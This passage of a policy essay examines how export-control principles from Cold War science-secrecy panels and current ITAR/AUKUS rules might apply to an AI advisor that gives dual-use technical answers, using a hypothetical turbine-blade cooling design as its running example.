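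Corson, in *What price security?*, summarised the panel's approach as building "high walls around narrow areas". The same criteria, applied to an advisor, could restrict much of engineering. The panel had warned against this outcome. It thought controls on basic research would have to cover wide areas of science, and that the damage to the economy and military progress would outweigh the benefits.

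The third criterion would still exclude a great deal, such as a better malaria drug or a cheaper way to purify water. But what it excludes depends on who the rival is, because an answer that adds nothing to a large army's power may matter a great deal to a group of twenty people. Wallerstein later recalled that the panel had anticipated a need to rethink restrictions once the Soviet bloc was no longer the main threat, but had only noted the point. By the 1990s, he wrote, officials recognised that biotechnology could help terrorist groups and states such as North Korea get weapons of mass destruction.

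The fourth criterion could suddenly stop applying. Once a rival had an equally good advisor, withholding answers would mainly hurt the keepers' own users. Officials would therefore have to keep checking what foreign systems can do.

The case for openness also changes. The panel valued openness largely because scientists correct one another's mistakes and build on one another's results. If the advisor does most of its own checking, secrecy may slow its research less than it would slow research by human scientists. Secrecy would then mainly harm the people who need the advisor's answers.

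### A better way to cool a turbine blade

Suppose a power company asks the advisor for a better way to cool its turbine blades. A gas turbine burns fuel and sends the hot gas past rows of blades, which turn a generator. Hotter gas generally produces more electricity from the same fuel. The National Academies' *Advanced Technologies for Gas Turbines* (2020) calls for combustion systems that can withstand the heat and pressure of high-efficiency designs. The gas is already hot enough to ruin the blades, so manufacturers pass cooler air through channels inside them.

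Engineers measure the result by cooling effectiveness, φ = (G − B)/(G − A), where G is the temperature of the gas, B that of the blade and A that of the cooling air. Suppose the air arrives at 450°C, the blade must not exceed 950°C, and the present design has an effectiveness of 0.565. The gas can then reach about 1,600°C. The advisor designs a new channel that raises the effectiveness to 0.60 with the same amount of air, and the limit rises to 1,700°C. (These figures are invented.)

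The company burns less fuel. An air force that put the same channels in a fighter engine could also run its gas hotter and get more thrust without making the engine larger. Rival states want this kind of knowledge. A CIA table that Corson reprinted lists turbine blade manufacturing and jet-engine design among the Western know-how the Soviet Union had acquired.

American officials have already had to divide aircraft engine technology between civil and military uses. *Significant Items* (2007), a Commerce Department report, describes how technology for the hot section (the combustor and turbine) of commercial aircraft engines moved from the Munitions List to the Commerce list under "enhanced control". According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Significant items* (2024), exporting this technology requires a licence for every country except Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom. The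 finished engine can be easier to export than the knowledge behind it. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2020/1749* (2020) exempts certain engines that use hot section technology if civil aviation authorities have certified them for non-military aircraft.

An answer about a power station may fall outside a rule on aircraft engines. But technology for a listed engine can stay controlled even when it is used in a less restricted machine, as with the thermal camera, so the company's question does not settle whether the answer is controlled.

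The people overseeing the advisor could judge each request by its subject. But if they forbid questions about turbine cooling, every power company burns more fuel than it would with the advisor's help, and if they allow them, fighter engines get the same improved cooling channels.

Judging the user works better at first, since the keepers can confirm that the company exists and runs power stations. But power companies seldom make their own blades, so this one would take the answer to a turbine manufacturer, and some turbine manufacturers also build military engines. The keepers would also have to check the manufacturer, its foundry and the foreign staff of both.

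The company's stated purpose is true, but that doesn't help much in deciding whether to answer. Purpose tests screen out liars and people who admit to building weapons, but an answer given to this honest company would be equally useful to a designer of fighter engines if it leaked.

The advisor's remaining option is to limit the detail it gives, but how much detail is safe depends on what the rival already knows. The Corson panel considered the manufacturing "recipe" the critical part, because a scientific concept has little practical use without one. The advisor could therefore explain the new channel in general terms and withhold the method of casting it. But the company can't build a blade from a general explanation. And a rival with good foundries may lack only the concept, in which case the general explanation is the part to withhold. The Bucy report made a similar point about conceptual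 jumps.

None of the four tests distinguishes the power station from the fighter, because they all take the answer as fixed. The advisor could instead look for an answer that is useful only to a power station. Manufacturers have built large turbines that cool some hot parts with steam, which a power station can supply but a fighter cannot. A steam-cooled design might cost more or save less fuel than the best air-cooled one, but it would help an air force much less. This is probably the most promising way to give civilian help without military advantage, at least where the two uses differ physically. The keepers would still have to trust the advisor's judgement about what will transfer to military use.

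### Four ways to run the advisor

The first design is a list of forbidden subjects, like the nuclear classifier that Anthropic built with government laboratories. It works in seconds and treats every user alike, so nobody has to prove their nationality. Nuclear weapons design has few civilian uses, so forbidding it would block little legitimate work.

People compiled the Pentagon's list of critical technologies by taking military systems apart piece by piece to see what went into them. According to Corson, the list included high-vacuum technology and ways of making magnets that industry used every day. An advisor would find many more connections between military systems and everyday technology, which would lengthen the list and make it more troublesome. Vague wording would not help, because people avoid anything that might be forbidden. In a 2002 statement that Energy Daily republished, the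 American academies warned that poorly defined categories of sensitive information stifle scientific creativity.

A rival could also ask the advisor thousands of questions and learn from its refusals where it has found something. The National Academies panel thought the most important fact about a technology is probably that it exists, because other governments can then start their own programmes with confidence. The keepers could hide the advisor's discoveries by having it refuse whole subjects, but it would then withhold much harmless information too.

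The second design licenses users. It resembles the deemed export system, and Commerce used a version of it in June 2026 when it let approved organisations use Mythos. A licensed power company could receive the complete recipe. The keepers could also read all of an organisation's questions together, which would give them a better chance of noticing a weapons project split into parts. I think this is the best of the four designs for the turbine.

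Even if a licensee is honest, a thief can steal the advisor's answer or a careless supplier can leak it. Licensing would also give officials great power over industry. If the advisor is much better than any human consultant, a company without a licence may be unable to compete, so officials would in effect choose which companies survive. Large firms with lawyers would probably get their licences first.

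Under the third design, new answers stay secret until someone has reviewed them, much as Restricted Data rules and invention secrecy orders already hold back some discoveries. Mark and Scher describe an episode from early nuclear physics that supports this approach. Physicists in the United States voluntarily withheld a measurement showing that graphite would work well in a reactor, where it slows the neutrons that keep the chain reaction going. German scientists got the wrong result from their own graphite measurement, an error the withheld paper might have corrected. They turned to heavy water instead and could never get enough of it.

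Those physicists knew immediately what their measurement meant, and they had only a few papers to hold back. An advisor's reviewers might not know right away what an answer means, and they might have many more to review. If 10,000 new answers a day needed review and each waited 60 days, the time the Corson panel allowed for reviewing a manuscript, 600,000 would be waiting at any moment.

The keepers would also have to decide what happens to answers still unreviewed at the deadline. If these are released, an overloaded office will let out answers no one has checked, but if they stay secret, the backlog can become permanent without anyone having decided that it should. The Corson panel wanted the government to record and count the restrictions it placed on research. Doing the same for withheld answers would at least show how large the backlog had become.

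The last design publishes every answer. It extends the exemption for open research, and it follows the reasoning that the National Academies panel called "security by accomplishment." In the panel's example, the United States freely shared information about the transistor in the early 1950s, and the panel credited this with stimulating the industry and giving the country a great lead in electronics. Publication would also keep the advisor's owners from hoarding its discoveries, a danger that the other three designs make worse.

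The panel accepted the risks of openness because it believed American industry could turn ideas into products faster than its adversaries could. An advisor that guides any reader through production would reduce that lead. Publication also can't be undone, and a published method of making a virus spread more easily could cause harm long before anyone developed a defence. The power company might never ask its question if competitors could read the answer, and the question itself might reveal the company's trade secrets.

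Combining the designs would avoid the worst failure of each. There would be a short forbidden list for weapons of mass destruction, licences for detailed production methods and open publication for most science. Regulators would still have to decide which answers belong in which group, the judgement they are least able to make.

### Who is foreign when allies share it

All four designs assume that one state owns and runs the advisor. If several states paid for it and ran it together, a British user might be a part-owner and still be a foreign person under American law. The nearest existing model is an ITAR exemption for Australia and the United Kingdom, the United States' partners in the AUKUS defence partnership.

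The exemption took effect in September 2024. It removes the licence requirement for many transfers among approved parties without changing the definition of a foreign person. An American company must be registered with the State Department. A private British or Australian recipient must be an "Authorized User", meaning that the governments have vetted it. According to the State Department, more than 700 had qualified by the end of 2025. Information and expert help are both eligible, but only if they are provided to or within the three countries and their value is below the threshold for notifying Congress. The exemption does not cover making certain major military equipment abroad.

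The item must also not appear on the State Department's Excluded Technology List, which includes nuclear weapons, certain chemical and biological agents, parts specific to the F-22 fighter, and methods for designing crewed submarines. Embree and Fein object that the list also covers almost all missile technology, which they think hurts allied production while China, Russia and Iran spread missiles anyway. Over a three-month period, about 18 percent of licence requests for the two countries involved something on the list. The department handled those requests in an average of 16.6 days, which is fast for a licence but very slow for someone waiting for an AI advisor's answer.

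The list excludes any item in Category XXI, which covers items that no other part of the Munitions List describes, unless the department has specifically made that item eligible. An advisor's most original military answers would probably fall in that category, so even the closest allies would have to wait for an American decision.

Allies also change their own laws to gain access. Britain and Australia created comparable exemptions for the United States. Control over access gives Washington leverage, as an older exemption for Canada shows. After the State Department had cut several items from it, Canada agreed in 1999 to improve its export controls, and in 2001 the department announced a much wider exemption, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026).

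Weapons that a British company makes from data received under the exemption also remain subject to the ITAR, and sending them to a fourth country needs American authorisation. The State Department has said that it regulates an American firm's advice to Australia's defence ministry, even when the firm uses only Australian information, partly because it wants a say in how American expertise is used. If the advisor counted as American expertise, Washington could claim the same say over an Australian's question about Australian equipment. Australia and Britain, as part-owners, could make the same claim about everyone else's questions.

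Each of the three governments keeps its own excluded list, and the State Department expects that the lists will never match perfectly. A shared advisor could give an answer to users in all three countries only if the answer appeared on none of the lists. Suppose each list blocked 18 percent of requests. Together, the lists would block 18 percent if they were identical and 54 percent if they did not overlap. Each new member could therefore reduce what everyone receives. Embree and Fein propose that the United States instead sort allies into tiers, give each tier different privileges, and withdraw them from a country that stopped meeting its obligations. That would be simpler to run, but the allies would be customers of an American advisor rather than its joint owners.

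One part of the AUKUS rules comes close to redefining "foreign". A British or Australian citizen who also holds another nationality can receive classified items without a further licence if he works for an approved organisation and has a high enough security clearance. This applies even if his other passport is from a country to which the United States normally refuses to export arms. Three governments that shared an advisor could extend this approach, so that clearance and employer mattered more than citizenship. This would suit a few thousand engineers better than the general public, most of whom will never hold a clearance.

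Even within this alliance, it is unclear whether the power company would need permission to receive the recipe. A British company could probably receive it without a licence if Commerce treated the new cooling channel as technology for commercial engines. But the Excluded Technology List also covers manufacturing know-how for military gas turbine engines. If the State Department decided that the channel belonged on that list, the company would have to apply for permission.
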